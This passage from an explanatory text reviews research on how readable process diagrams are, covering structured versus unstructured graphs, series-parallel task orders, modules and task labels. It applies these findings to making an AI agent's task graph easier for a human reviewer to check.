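Dividing an AND split is harder to justify. Suppose six tasks run in parallel between one split and one join, and the split and join have seven arcs each. Arranging the tasks in two groups of three reduces the average connector degree from 7 to 3.7 but adds four connectors. It also increases the distance between tasks in different groups from 1 to 3, which affects 9 of the 15 possible pairs. In Figl and Laue's experiment, scores were 8 to 10 percentage points lower on questions at distance 3 than on those at distance 1. The distance-3 questions may have been harder for other reasons too, but the comparison shows that a better average degree can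 have drawbacks.

Dividing the tasks also helps the reader little, because all six still run and can still run in any order. A modeler should group parallel tasks only if the groups mean something, for example if three concern the supplier and three concern the budget. Moving arcs merely to reduce branches would be worse. If an agent made "Get reviews" wait for "Get prices" so that fewer arcs left "Find suppliers", the graph would look simpler but would show a false dependency, and the work would take longer.

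For the same reason, a review tool should list the busiest nodes instead of relying on the average, which small connectors elsewhere can lower.

In BPMN, a task with several incoming arcs behaves as if an XOR join came before it, as Dumas and colleagues explain. In a task graph, such a task waits for all its incoming arcs. If the task graph is shown in BPMN, someone who knows the notation could therefore conclude that "Compare offers" runs three times, once each for prices, reviews and delivery times. Drawing the AND joins prevents this misreading but makes the graph larger. For readers who don't know BPMN, a short note that every task waits for all its incoming arrows may be enough.

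### How to show loops and choices

People misread loops most often, so the first option is to leave out the backward arc. MQSeries Workflow allowed repetition only for an entire subprocess, so its graphs had no backward arcs. An agent can do the same by drawing the repeated tasks as one block and labeling it "Repeat until the tests pass, at most three times". The label also includes the repetition limit, which a backward arc does not show.

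Some processes need a visible loop because the reviewer has to approve the repetition itself. The expense office, for example, may want to see that a corrected claim goes through both checks again. The diagram should then include a note on what the loop makes possible, such as "After a correction, the claim can still be paid or rejected" next to the XOR split. Figl and Laue similarly suggest listing a diagram's most important constraints and impossible runs alongside it. A program could generate such a list for an agent's graph, starting with tasks that look mutually exclusive but can both run because of a loop.

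A choice outside a loop is much less of a problem. Even students with little modeling knowledge got 75% of the XOR questions right, only six percentage points less than for plain sequences. So an agent has little reason to leave a real decision out of the graph to keep it simple. If it has already decided which branch to take, it can draw only that branch. If the decision depends on a result it doesn't have yet, an XOR split with a condition on each branch lets the reviewer check both outcomes before the work starts.

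## Making the graph structured

Two diagrams with the same types of connectors can differ in how their splits and joins pair up. In a structured diagram, each split has a matching join of the same type, and the pairs nest like brackets, with inner pairs closing before outer ones.

### The same process with and without matching brackets

An office pays a customer either in cash or by bank transfer. Afterwards it updates the account and informs the customer, in either order or at the same time. The two versions below simplify an example from *Structuring Acyclic Process Models* (Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and Dumas, 2012).

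```
Structured
start → XOR1 ─┬→ Pay in cash ────┬→ XOR2 → AND1 ─┬→ Update account ──┬→ AND2 → end
              └→ Transfer money ─┘               └→ Inform customer ─┘

Unstructured
start → XOR1
XOR1 → Pay in cash → AND1
XOR1 → Transfer money → AND2
AND1 → XOR2 and XOR3
AND2 → XOR2 and XOR3
XOR2 → Update account → AND3
XOR3 → Inform customer → AND3 → end
```

A reader may want to know whether the office always informs the customer. In the structured version, the choice ends at XOR2, so the reader can ignore how the office paid and look only at the AND block, where both tasks always run.

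In the unstructured version, the reader has to remember the payment method until the last join. Each method has its own AND split, and the four arcs leaving these splits cross on their way to two XOR joins. The reader must trace the arcs separately for cash and for a transfer, checking that each method has exactly one arc to each XOR join. If the arc from AND2 to XOR3 were missing, every bank transfer would get stuck at AND3, and a reader who had traced only the cash payment would not notice.

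Here the structured version is also smaller, with 10 nodes instead of 12, but often it is larger. If two alternative branches join in the middle of a block, everything from that join to the end of the block may have to appear in both branches. For example, the redrawn complaint process has an archiving task in each referral branch.

### What happened when researchers restructured real diagrams

Structuredness has the largest coefficient in the error regression, but its sign was unexpected in the 73-student experiment. Studies like these compare diagrams of different processes, so an unstructured diagram may be hard to read because the process is complicated. *Understanding Business Process Models* (Dumas, La Rosa and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same process.

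The researchers started with a public library of diagrams from IBM's consulting work. Of 533 correct diagrams, 59 were unstructured. They restructured these with BPStruct, a program that implements the method of Polyvyanyy and colleagues, and checked the results by hand. Eleven diagrams had loops with more than one exit, like the loop in the loan request. Such a loop can only be structured with an extra variable that records how the loop ended, so for these diagrams they used the most structured version the program could produce.

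| Average per diagram | Unstructured | Structured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes (tasks and connectors) | 25.2 | 38.1 | +51% |
| Tasks | 16.8 | 25.8 | +53% |
| Connectors | 8.4 | 12.3 | +46% |
| Arcs | 30.0 | 44.8 | +49% |
| Average connector degree | 3.42 | 3.30 | −3% |
| Cross-connectivity | 0.051 | 0.045 | −13% |
| Density | 0.161 | 0.124 | −23% |

Dumas and colleagues see a trade-off in these figures between the drawback of larger size and the benefit of lower values for the last three metrics. The evidence for that benefit is weak. Density falls whenever a graph grows, and the ratio of arcs to nodes barely changed (1.19 before, 1.18 after). Lower cross-connectivity means weaker links between nodes, which is not obviously an advantage. The metrics therefore show that restructuring made these diagrams about 50% larger, but they provide little evidence about whether it made them clearer.

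For the second part of the study, the researchers chose eight of the diagrams and tested both versions on students in the tenth week of a process modeling course at Queensland University of Technology. Each student saw four structured and four unstructured diagrams on paper, never two versions of the same one, and answered six questions about each. The tasks had letters as labels, so students couldn't guess the answers from the content. A typical question was whether F can run in a case where J runs. After excluding implausible responses and students with a lot of modeling experience, the researchers analyzed the answers of the remaining 55.

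| Diagram | Loops | Nodes, before → after | Connectors, before → after | Score, unstructured | Score, structured | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 21 → 30 | 7 → 5 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 0.776 |
| 2 | no | 16 → 24 | 6 → 5 | 4.64 | 4.85 | 0.853 |
| 3 | yes | 16 → 21 | 6 → 8 | 3.85 | 3.32 | 0.032 |
| 4 | yes | 20 → 33 | 7 → 14 | 4.46 | 5.07 | 0.009 |
| 5 | no | 26 → 32 | 8 → 10 | 4.70 | 4.43 | 0.023 |
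| 6 | no | 24 → 27 | 9 → 8 | 4.32 | 4.89 | 0.011 |
| 7 | yes | 18 → 21 | 7 → 8 | 4.56 | 4.18 | 0.121 |
| 8 | yes | 24 → 25 | 8 → 7 | 3.57 | 4.30 | 0.122 |

(The paper also gives the unstructured score for diagram 6 as 3.32, but only 4.32 fits the reported overall average of 4.35.)

Averaged over the eight diagrams, students answered 4.42 of the six questions correctly with the structured versions and 4.30 with the unstructured ones. Dumas and colleagues found no overall effect of structure. Four diagrams showed a significant difference, two favoring the structured version and two the unstructured. None of these differences meets the threshold of a strict correction for eight tests, a *p* below about 0.006. The students' theoretical knowledge had a larger effect than structure on the diagrams where both were significant.

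The smaller, unstructured version scored higher for diagrams 3, 5 and 7, and practically as well for diagram 1. The change in the number of connectors fits these results better than growth in the total number of nodes, which doesn't explain them because the three diagrams that grew most (1, 2 and 4) all scored at least slightly higher after restructuring. Restructuring added connectors to all three diagrams that became harder and removed some from four of the five that became easier. The fifth, diagram 4, scored clearly better despite having twice as many connectors. Dumas and colleagues suggest that structure helps if it doesn't increase the number of connectors.

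This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not an established result. Even if connectors had no influence, the three diagrams that became harder would all be among the four with added connectors about 7% of the time. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after looking at several other properties. Still, the rule agrees with other findings that connectors cause more trouble than tasks. In diagram 1, the number of tasks and events rose from 14 to 25 while the number of connectors fell from 7 to 5, and the score stayed the same.

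Students also rated how difficult each diagram was. In seven of the eight pairs, the version rated harder on average had the lower score, and in the eighth, the average ratings were equal. The 73-student experiment found that individual ratings are weak evidence of understanding, but the average rating from a few dozen readers may be good enough to choose between two versions of a diagram.

### Structure and nesting depth

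Restructuring can replace one tangled region with several nested blocks, and deep nesting could cancel the benefit. A diagram's overall depth had no significant effect on readers, but Figl and Laue found that the distance between two tasks did.

The effect of distance is less certain for deep nesting than for shallow. In Figl and Laue's first analysis, distance correlated at −0.37 with the share of correct answers, accounting for about 14% of the variation between questions. Only 17 of the 64 questions concerned tasks more than three levels apart. Distant pairs were also more likely to have a cut vertex between them, which may have made some of those questions easier.

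Distance is also a poor way to compare a structured diagram with an unstructured one. It counts the blocks between two tasks, and an unstructured region counts as a single block however tangled it is. Two tasks inside it can have a distance of 1 even if a reader has to trace a dozen arcs to see how they relate. Restructuring the region could raise the distance while making questions about the two tasks easier to answer.

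None of these experiments varied only the nesting depth. *Change Patterns for Model Creation* (2015) proposes one that would, but it would test people as they draw diagrams. Each participant would use ready-made editing operations to build one diagram with shallow nesting and one with deep nesting, and the researchers would compare mistakes, time and mental effort. Being able to see where a block begins and ends probably also matters for readers. In an eye-tracking study, *Guiding attention in flow-based conceptual models through consistent flow and pattern visibility* (2024), changes in arrow direction harmed comprehension less when the patterns in the diagram remained visible.

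### When a task graph is structured

A task graph has no loops or choices, which makes the question much simpler. It is structured if its order is series-parallel. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Series-parallel order*, defines this step by step. A single task is series-parallel. If *P* and *Q* are two series-parallel groups with no tasks in common, then so are these combinations:

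- *P* + *Q* (parallel), in which no task in one group waits for a task in the other.
- *P* * *Q* (series), in which every task in *Q* waits for every task in *P*.

The supplier plan with the late budget check fits this definition:

```
Find suppliers * (Get prices + Get reviews + Get delivery times)
    * Compare offers * Check budget * Recommend supplier
```

No such expression exists for the plan with the early check. The reason is a pattern of four tasks, which looks like the letter N when A and B are drawn above C and D:

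```
A → C
A → D
B → D
```

C needs only A, while D needs both A and B. In a series combination, two tasks must belong to the same group if neither waits for the other. This applies to A and B, B and C, and C and D, so all four tasks would be in one group and the other group would be empty. In a parallel combination, two tasks must belong to the same group if one waits for the other. This applies to A and C, A and D, and B and D, so all four would again be in one group. The N is therefore not series-parallel. It is the smallest such pattern, and every graph that isn't series-parallel contains an N.

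In the early-check plan, A is "Get prices", B is "Get reviews", C is "Check budget" and D is "Compare offers". "Get delivery times" can also serve as B, so the plan contains a second N.

A program can test even a very large graph quickly. *Parsing Flowcharts and Series-Parallel Graphs* (Valdes, 1978) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus arcs. If the graph passes, the method also gives a way to build it from the two operations. *The recognition of Series Parallel digraphs* (Valdes, Tarjan and Lawler, 1979) presents the method with its underlying theory.

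The test concerns the order of the tasks, not the arcs as drawn, so a structured graph can look unstructured if it has a redundant arc or if two tasks, C and D, both need A and B. In the second case, giving each task its own connector, as in the conversion under "Calculating the metrics", would produce two splits, two joins and four crossing arcs. A single AND join followed by a single AND split expresses the same order without crossings.

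### Two ways to remove an N

An agent can remove an N by adding a dependency or by duplicating a task. Suppose the agent can run any number of tasks in parallel, and the tasks in the supplier plan take these times in minutes: Find suppliers 2, Get prices 2, Get reviews 6, Get delivery times 3, Compare offers 4, Check budget 5, Recommend supplier 1. The table shows the number of connectors needed to give every split a matching join.

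| Version | Tasks | Connectors | Total nodes | Pairs newly put in order | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early check, unstructured | 7 | 4 | 11 | – | 13 min |
| Check budget also waits for reviews and delivery times | 7 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 14 min |
| Compare offers also waits for Check budget | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 14 min |
| Check budget waits for Compare offers (late check) | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 18 min |
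| Get prices appears twice | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 13 min |

Each of the three added dependencies produces a structured graph, but they add different amounts of time. Running the comparison after the budget check removes two connectors and adds one minute. The late check has the same number of nodes and adds five minutes.

The difference can be larger. If A and D take one minute each and B and C take nine, an N by itself takes 10 minutes. It takes 18 if C has to wait for B, but only 11 if D has to wait for C. A program should calculate the running time for each possible dependency before choosing one. Sometimes the dependency adds no time. If the budget check took four minutes or less, it could wait for the reviews and delivery times without delaying the recommendation.

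Duplicating "Get prices" keeps all the parallel work, with one copy supplying the budget check and the other the comparison. The plan still takes 13 minutes, but the agent does 25 minutes of work in total instead of 23. The more serious problem is that the two copies may return different prices, so the agent could approve an offer at one price and recommend it at another. Duplication is safest for tasks that take little work, always return the same result and have no side effects. An agent should never duplicate a task such as "Send payment".

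### Which diagrams can be structured without changing the process

Polyvyanyy and colleagues settled this question for diagrams without loops. Their three-step method applies to correct diagrams and doesn't handle OR connectors inside an unstructured region.

1. For every pair of tasks, determine whether one must come before the other, whether they exclude each other, or whether they can run in parallel.
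2. Find groups of tasks that have the same relationship to every task outside the group. Treat each group as a single task and continue until no more groups can be formed.
3. Turn each group into a block. Parallel tasks become an AND block, tasks that exclude each other become an XOR block, and tasks in a fixed order become a sequence.

Sometimes a group is none of these. If none of its tasks can run in parallel, techniques for removing "go to" statements from computer programs can still structure it. If some of its tasks can, Polyvyanyy and colleagues prove that no structured diagram has the same behavior. Their method may copy a task, but the copies are on alternative branches, so a run never executes both. When "Get prices" is duplicated, both copies run every time.

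They applied the method to the SAP Reference Model. After they excluded diagrams with loops, errors or unsuitable OR connectors, 40 unstructured diagrams remained.

| Connectors in the unstructured region | Diagrams | Can be structured |
|---|---|---|
| XOR only | 6 | 6 |
| AND only | 19 | 1 |
| XOR and AND | 15 | 12 |

The row for AND connectors is the relevant one for task graphs. Eighteen of the 19 diagrams in that row contained an N, and the other looked unstructured only because of a redundant arc. So if a task graph is still unstructured once a program ignores redundant arcs, the agent can't make it structured without changing the order of the work or repeating some of it. Among the 19 diagrams that could be structured, the new versions had 22% more nodes on average, and one grew by 62.5%.

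Whether a diagram can be structured also depends on what counts as the same behavior. Branching bisimulation, which Mendling and colleagues used to check the complaint process, treats two parallel tasks as equivalent to a choice of which to do first. By that standard, a program could structure any of these diagrams by replacing parallel work with a list of possible sequences, but the result would be much larger and have no parallel branches. Polyvyanyy and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, fully concurrent bisimulation, which also preserves which tasks can run at the same time.

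A graph that can't be structured as a whole may still have parts that can. Elliger, Polyvyanyy and Weske (2010) extended an earlier version of the method to such cases. In the early-check plan, "Get reviews" and "Get delivery times" have the same relationship to every other task, so they can form an AND block. This leaves one N, made up of the prices, the AND block, the budget check and the comparison. A review tool could draw everything else as ordinary blocks and point the reviewer to the N.

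### When restructuring pays

The experiments don't support structuring every graph at any cost. For an agent's task graph, the following order of steps fits the evidence:

1. Run the series-parallel test while ignoring redundant arcs. If the graph passes, draw it with matching splits and joins. This changes nothing about the work.
2. If it fails, try each dependency that would remove an N. Add one if it doesn't increase the number of connectors, the delay is acceptable and the agent will really run the tasks in that order. In the supplier plan, this means making the comparison wait for the budget check.
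3. Duplicate a task only if repeating it is harmless and the number of connectors doesn't rise.
4. Otherwise leave the graph unstructured and highlight the N.

For a process diagram with choices, the connector count is again the best available guide. Copying a few tasks onto alternative branches is probably worthwhile if it removes connectors, and doubtful if it adds them. But Diagram 4 shows that copying can be worthwhile even when it adds connectors, so if many people will use a diagram, it makes sense to test both versions on some of those people.

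The requirement in step 2 that the agent follow the new order is essential. If the reviewer saw a tidy graph while the agent ran the original, faster one, the reviewer would be approving an order that nothing enforces. In the supplier plan, the reviewer might see that the comparison comes after the budget check and conclude that the agent compares only affordable offers, which would be false if the agent actually starts both tasks at once. If the two tasks were an approval and a payment, the money could be gone before anyone approved it.

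Drawing a task twice when it runs only once also misleads the reviewer. If the comparison and the budget check use the result of the same price lookup, a wrong price affects both. A reviewer who sees two lookups may expect the budget check to expose the mistake. Drawing parallel tasks as a sequence hides other risks, such as two tasks changing the same file at the same time.

A program can catch these mismatches before the review. For each pair of tasks, it checks whether the drawn and executed graphs agree on which task must come first, if either. The supplier plan has only 21 pairs. If each task appears once and the graphs agree on every pair, they allow the same runs with the same parallel work. An added dependency should also have its own line style or a short label such as "order only", because the reviewer may otherwise assume the later task uses the earlier one's result.

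## Splitting a large graph into modules

A structured graph is also easier to divide. Each split and its matching join, with everything between them, can become a single node that opens as a separate diagram, called a module or sub-process. Guideline G7 recommends dividing diagrams of more than 50 elements but doesn't specify where to divide them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether modules help readers.

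### Finding a part that folds into one node

A single-entry single-exit fragment is a part of a graph with exactly one arc leading in and exactly one leading out. A program can fold such a fragment into one node without affecting the rest of the graph. Zugal, Soffer and colleagues (2012) note in *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models* that in notations such as BPMN and EPC, a modeler can turn any such fragment into a module.

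Suppose an agent plans to choose a supplier and place an order. With its connectors drawn, the plan has 11 tasks, 4 connectors and 17 arcs:

```
List needs → AND1
AND1 → Find suppliers → AND2
AND2 → Get prices → AND3
AND2 → Get reviews → AND3
AND2 → Get delivery times → AND3
AND3 → Compare offers → AND4
AND1 → Read budget → Set limit → AND4
AND4 → Choose supplier → Get approval → Send order
```

A program can test whether the research on offers forms a fragment:

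1. Choose an entry arc and an exit arc, here "AND1 → Find suppliers" and "Compare offers → AND4".
2. From Find suppliers, follow every arrow except the exit arc and collect the nodes along the way. This gives Find suppliers, AND2, the three "Get" tasks, AND3 and Compare offers.
3. Check the border. The nodes form a fragment if the entry arc leads in, the exit arc leads out and no other arc connects them to the rest of the graph.
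4. Replace the fragment with one node, such as "Research offers".

The test succeeds, and folding the seven nodes into one shrinks the graph from 15 nodes to 9. There are only 17 × 16 = 272 ways to choose an entry arc and a different exit arc, so the program can try them all. It will also find "Read budget" with "Set limit", and the whole region from AND1 to AND4. Some candidates overlap. For example, the block of "Get" tasks forms one fragment with "Find suppliers" and another with "Compare offers". The program can list the possible modules, but someone still has to choose among them.

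### When another arc crosses the border

Suppose the agent also needs the prices to set the spending limit. The new arc from "Get prices" to "Set limit" is a second way out of the research, so the test fails. The agent could instead fold the whole region from AND1 to AND4, but then the top level would no longer show that the plan involves a budget. Or it could fold "Research offers" anyway and draw a second arc from it to "Set limit". A reader would probably think this arc means that all the research must finish before the agent sets the limit, when only the prices must be ready. A label such as "prices only" would prevent that misreading.

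Folding tasks into modules can even make a graph appear to have a loop when it has none. If "Compare offers" also needs the spending limit, the tasks still have a clear order: get prices, set the limit, compare offers. But if the agent folds the research into one module and the two budget tasks into another, arrows run between the modules in both directions. The top level then looks as if the agent goes back and forth, although each task runs once.

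Zugal and colleagues studied declarative diagrams, which state rules such as "B can run only after A" and allow everything the rules don't forbid. A rule can't connect a task inside a module to one outside it. But if every task in the module has the same rule, a single rule for the whole module can replace the separate ones. In their example about writing a scientific paper, three revision tasks are forbidden once the paper has been accepted, so one rule for "Revise paper" replaces three. An agent can simplify a task graph in the same way. If every task in a module must wait for an approval, one arrow from the approval to the module is enough.

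### Choosing which tasks belong together

The border test checks only the arcs, so a fragment can qualify even if its tasks are unrelated. Zugal and colleagues require the tasks in a declarative module to serve a common purpose. When the module "Revise paper" is finished, the reader knows a revised paper exists, however many times someone worked on it. The same requirement makes sense for a task graph, because a module without a purpose is hard to name.

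Modelers can also group tasks by the data they use or by who does the work. *Criteria and Heuristics for Business Process Model Decomposition* reviews these and other approaches, and describes an experiment that divided a process first at breakpoints between its phases and then, separately, by data. The resulting diagrams had very similar metric values, but that doesn't show that people would read them equally well.

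Grouping tasks by who does them can produce many crossing arcs. Suppose one agent does all the web searches in the supplier plan: finding suppliers and getting prices, reviews and delivery times. Counting the arcs between tasks and the one from the prices to the spending limit, this group has three arcs inside it and five across its border. Adding "Compare offers" gives it six inside and three across. Grouping by worker helps readers who want to know what each agent can access, but grouping by purpose leaves fewer dependencies to trace between diagrams.

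A program that looked for tightly connected tasks would also produce groupings like the second one. In *Human and automatic modularizations of process models to enhance their comprehension*, Reijers, Mendling and Dijkman (2011) explored several criteria for finding modules automatically and considered connectedness the most promising. This supports using connectedness to propose modules, but a person or a language model should still check that each proposed module has a recognizable purpose.

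How a graph is divided into modules may affect how well people understand it. Johannsen and colleagues divided diagrams in three ways that followed a set of decomposition rules to different degrees. The rules include keeping related elements together and limiting the connections between modules. People understood the diagrams that followed all the rules better than those that broke some. The experiment didn't include an undivided version, so it doesn't show whether even the best modules helped.

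### Hiding detail and splitting attention

Zugal and colleagues attribute the mixed results to two opposing effects. A module hides details that the reader doesn't need, which leaves fewer things to consider and makes the overall pattern easier to see. But to answer a question that depends on tasks in different modules, the reader must switch between diagrams, remember what was in each and work out how they fit together. Psychologists call the extra effort of combining separated information the split-attention effect.

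These questions about the original supplier plan show the difference. The two modules are "Research offers" and "Set budget", which contains "Read budget" and "Set limit".

| Question | What the reader must look at | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent get approval before it sends the order? | the top level | Yes |
| Can the agent get prices and reviews at the same time? | Research offers | Yes |
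| Must the agent read the budget before it compares the offers? | both modules and the top level | No |

Modules should help most with the approval question, because the reader can ignore what is inside the modules. The budget question is probably easier in the undivided graph, where both tasks are visible at once.

Diagram size should matter too, because larger diagrams have more detail to hide. Splitting a small diagram hides little but still makes the reader switch between modules, so Zugal and colleagues expect it to make no difference or to do harm.

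### Experiments with and without modules

Reijers and colleagues asked 28 consultants questions about two real-life processes, each drawn with and without modules. Modules made no significant difference for one process, but the consultants did better with them for the other. The researchers suggest this is because the second process had more modules. With only two processes, though, any other difference between them could also be responsible, including the choice of questions.

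Zugal and colleagues tested their explanation with nine people who had experience in process modeling. Each person read four declarative diagrams, two with modules and two without, and answered eight questions about each. Half of the questions were designed so that hiding detail would help, and the other half required the reader to combine information from different places. After each question, they rated their mental effort. The researchers divided each rating by that person's average, so 1.00 means average effort.

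| Type of question | Measure | Without modules | With modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from hidden detail | relative effort | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| | correct answers | 99% | 96% |
| Requires combining information | relative effort | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| | correct answers | 96% | 89% |

Both differences in effort were significant (p = 0.043), but neither difference in correct answers was. When the researchers combined all the questions, average effort was 1.00 for both versions. They warn that an experiment can miss both effects if it mixes the two types of question.

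The warning is sensible, but the calculation doesn't support it. The two effort values in each column average 1.00, apparently because the researchers divided each rating by the person's average for the same diagram. In that case, the combined result would be 1.00 whatever effect modules had, and the two significant results are one result counted twice. That result shows that modules changed which questions felt harder, but not whether they reduced effort overall.

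People answered 133 of 144 questions correctly with modules and 140 without. The researchers traced only 4 of the 11 mistakes in the modular diagrams to the modules themselves. In a diagram about software development, one person had to judge whether "Write code" must come before "Merge fix". The person said yes because the module containing "Write code" had to come first. But "Write code" was optional within that module, so the correct answer was no. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a task graph if a module contains a conditional task, such as getting reviews only for new suppliers.

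Before answering the questions, people described what each process was for. For the two larger diagrams, this took less relative effort with modules than without (1.55 against 1.93), while for the two smaller ones it took more (1.72 against 1.43). The pattern fits the theory, but each comparison is based on only 18 descriptions.

One of the larger diagrams covered three separate jobs at an electronics company. People who saw it with modules mentioned the jobs after 17% of their description time, compared with 62% for those who saw it without modules. The other large diagram consisted mostly of rules about order, and people read it from beginning to end without looking for larger groups. Since the arcs of a task graph also represent rules about order, its readers may gain less from modules than readers of other declarative diagrams.

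### When folding made reading worse

The largest comparison consists of two experiments, one with 60 employees of a multinational company and one with 140 graduate students. Company representatives selected two of its processes, and the researchers drew each as a BPMN diagram in three versions:

- *Flat:* every task in one diagram.
- *Outlined:* the same diagram, with a frame around each group of related tasks.
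- *Folded:* each group as one node, with its contents in a separate diagram.

Half of the participants read the diagrams on large sheets of paper and half on a computer, where a folded module opened when they pointed at it. Each person answered nine questions about each process. Three required only the top level of the folded version, three only the inside of one module, and three both.

The total scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.09), but people scored significantly lower on questions about the inside of one module with the folded version than with either of the others. That test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, which would remain significant after correcting for testing three types of question. Scores on the other two types didn't differ significantly, and neither did the number of correct answers per unit of time. People also found the flat version easier to understand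 than the folded one.

This contradicts a simple form of the theory, under which hiding detail should help readers answer questions about a single module. The researchers suggest that people lost time and attention finding the right module, and that seeing a group of tasks in context helped them understand it. Hiding the rest of the process is useful only once the reader has opened the right module, a step the flat version didn't require.

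The outlined version scored about as well as the flat one, so the frames had no measurable benefit or harm. Expert opinion would have suggested otherwise, since the 15 modeling experts whom Figl, Koschmider and Kriglstein asked preferred modules in separate diagrams to modules that open in place.

These experiments divided each process in only one way, which the company's experts had checked. Different modules might have produced a different result. The diagrams also showed several participants exchanging messages, which task graphs usually don't.

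### The cost of crossing a border

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, measured where readers lose time. They divided a logistics process with 41 tasks into six modules and recorded the eye movements of 46 people as they answered eight questions. Participants could view only one module at a time. Half of the questions concerned two tasks in the same module, and half tasks in different modules.

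| Average | Same module | Different modules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 74% |
| Time per question | 54 s | 118 s |
| Time until they had looked at both tasks | 28 s | 45 s |
| Time from then until the answer | 25 s | 78 s |
| Difficulty, from 0 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

No participant did better on the questions that crossed modules. About three quarters of the extra time came after people had found both tasks, so a search box or links between modules would solve only part of the problem. Working out how the tasks were related was harder and could require switching back and forth several times.

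Splitting the diagram into modules probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Schreiber and colleagues had no undivided version for comparison, and Figl and Laue found that distant tasks are harder to compare even within one diagram. The modules were also connected through the states of documents and containers. To relate two tasks, a reader might have to notice that one module changes a container's state to "lifted" and that another can't start until then. An arrow between two modules in a task graph should be easier to follow than a connection of this kind.

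The participants were also told to read each question separately and not to build up an understanding of the whole process. Someone reviewing an agent's plan would try to understand all of it, and might cross module borders more easily after studying every module. Schreiber and colleagues suggest several aids, including an overview of all modules, simulation, and chatbots that explain dependencies on request, but didn't test any of them.

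### How to divide an agent's task graph

The evidence supports outlining groups before folding them. If the whole graph is legible on one screen or page, frames with short names show which tasks belong together without hiding any. Folding makes more sense when the reader would otherwise have to scroll through the graph or shrink it until the labels are unreadable. In the experiments with employees and students, people scored higher on paper than on a computer, so a graph that works as a large printout may be hard to use on a laptop.

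When folding is necessary, one level of modules is nearly always enough. If each diagram has at most 15 nodes, a top level and one level below it can hold up to 15 × 15 = 225 tasks. A further level would give the reader more module borders to cross. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues ran a series of experiments on statecharts, which show the states a system can be in, and found that deeper nesting made the diagrams harder to understand.

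Zugal and colleagues cite recommended module sizes ranging from 5–7 elements to 50, and none of the experiments here varied module size to find the best one. The modules in the logistics process had six to eight tasks each, and people answered almost every question about a single module correctly, so that size is manageable. Very small modules achieve little. For example, folding "Read budget" and "Set limit" into one module removes only one node from the top level and gives the reader another diagram to open.

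Smaller modules also separate more tasks. If an agent divides 60 tasks into ten modules of six, 92% of all task pairs are split between modules, compared with 76% for four modules of 15. Reviewers won't need to compare most of these pairs, so the agent should keep the tasks they do need to compare in the same module, even if the modules end up unequal in size. About 5 to 15 tasks per module is a reasonable starting point.

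Some tasks and dependencies should remain visible at the top level whatever the size of the graph:

- *Approvals and actions that are hard to undo.* If "Get approval" and "Send order" were both inside a module called "Complete purchase", the reviewer couldn't see from the top level whether the agent asks before it spends money. Summaries of an agent's finished work can hide mistakes in a similar way, as described under "What happens when people review an agent's work".
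- *Arcs that start or end in the middle of a module.* The arrow should name the result it carries, such as "prices only", so that the reader doesn't assume the whole module must finish first.
- *Results that several modules use.* The reviewer should be able to see, for example, that the research and the budget depend on the same list of prices.
- *Conditions.* A module that may skip some of its tasks should have a mark on its node, because readers may otherwise assume that everything inside it runs.

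A program can also answer some questions that involve more than one module before the reviewer asks them. For each payment, deletion or message to a customer, it can list every check that must come first, including those in other modules. The reviewer still has to judge whether the list is complete, but doesn't have to piece it together from several diagrams.

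## Writing labels, laying out the graph and choosing readers

A program can list the checks that come before a payment, but the reviewer still has to know what each check involves. In a task graph, the label is often the only information they have about that. Labels, layout and the reader's own knowledge also affect how quickly people can follow the arcs.

### The evidence for verb-object labels

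In the experiment behind guideline G6, 29 postgraduates at Eindhoven University of Technology judged verb-object labels such as "send letter" to be less ambiguous and more useful than action-noun labels such as "letter sending". These ratings do not measure comprehension, but Mendling and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that the verb-object style produces better models "in terms of understanding".

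In *The Impact of Activity Labeling Styles on Process Model Quality*, Mendling and Reijers (2008) found the same preference in a survey comparing three labeling styles from the SAP Reference Model. The two publications share authors and a collection of diagrams, so neither independently confirms the other.

The labels themselves provide a stronger argument. Leopold, Smirnov and Mendling examined about 6,000 task labels from the SAP collection in *Recognising Activity Labeling Styles in Business Process Models* (2011). One label begins "Plan data transfer". A neighboring event shows that the task is to transfer plan data, but the label reads like an instruction to plan a transfer of data. Other labels name no action ("Warehouse"), no object ("Shipping") or several actions at once ("Installation, dismantling and modification of equipment"). Only about 3% of the labels fell outside the regular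 grammatical styles, so most of the ambiguity comes from ordinary phrases.

Leopold and colleagues wrote a program that recognizes these styles. To decide whether a word like "plan" is a verb, it checks how neighboring events use the word, then other labels, and finally a dictionary database. An agent's task graph has no events, so the best clue is missing for both the program and the reader. Adding an article such as "the" is often enough to replace it, since "Plan the data transfer" is hard to confuse with "Transfer the plan data".

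### Three labels that a reviewer can't check

The following labels could all appear in an agent's plan.

| Vague label | Problem | Label a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier data | There is no action. The agent could be reading, changing or deleting the data. | Read prices on the three suppliers' websites |
| Plan update | "Plan" could be a verb or a noun. The agent might change a plan or only prepare a change. | Add the new delivery date to the project plan |
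| Handle refund | "Handle" could mean checking the refund or paying it. | Refund up to €200 to the customer's card |

"Handle refund" has a verb and an object, so it complies with G6 and would pass a program that checks only grammar. A stricter program could flag vague verbs such as "handle", "process" and "manage". If a task spends money, sends a message or deletes something, the program could require the label to include the amount, the recipient or the location. The agent's tools then have to enforce that detail. If the payment tool accepts any amount, the agent could refund more than €200 even though the reviewer approved a refund of "up to €200".

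The new labels have seven to nine words instead of two, so they take longer to read. Leopold, Smirnov and Mendling (2009), in *On Labeling Quality in Business Process Models*, connect a label's quality with its length as well as its style. A reasonable compromise is a verb, an object and the one detail that decides whether the action is acceptable. The rest can go in a description that opens when the reviewer selects the task.

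### Words make the arcs harder to follow

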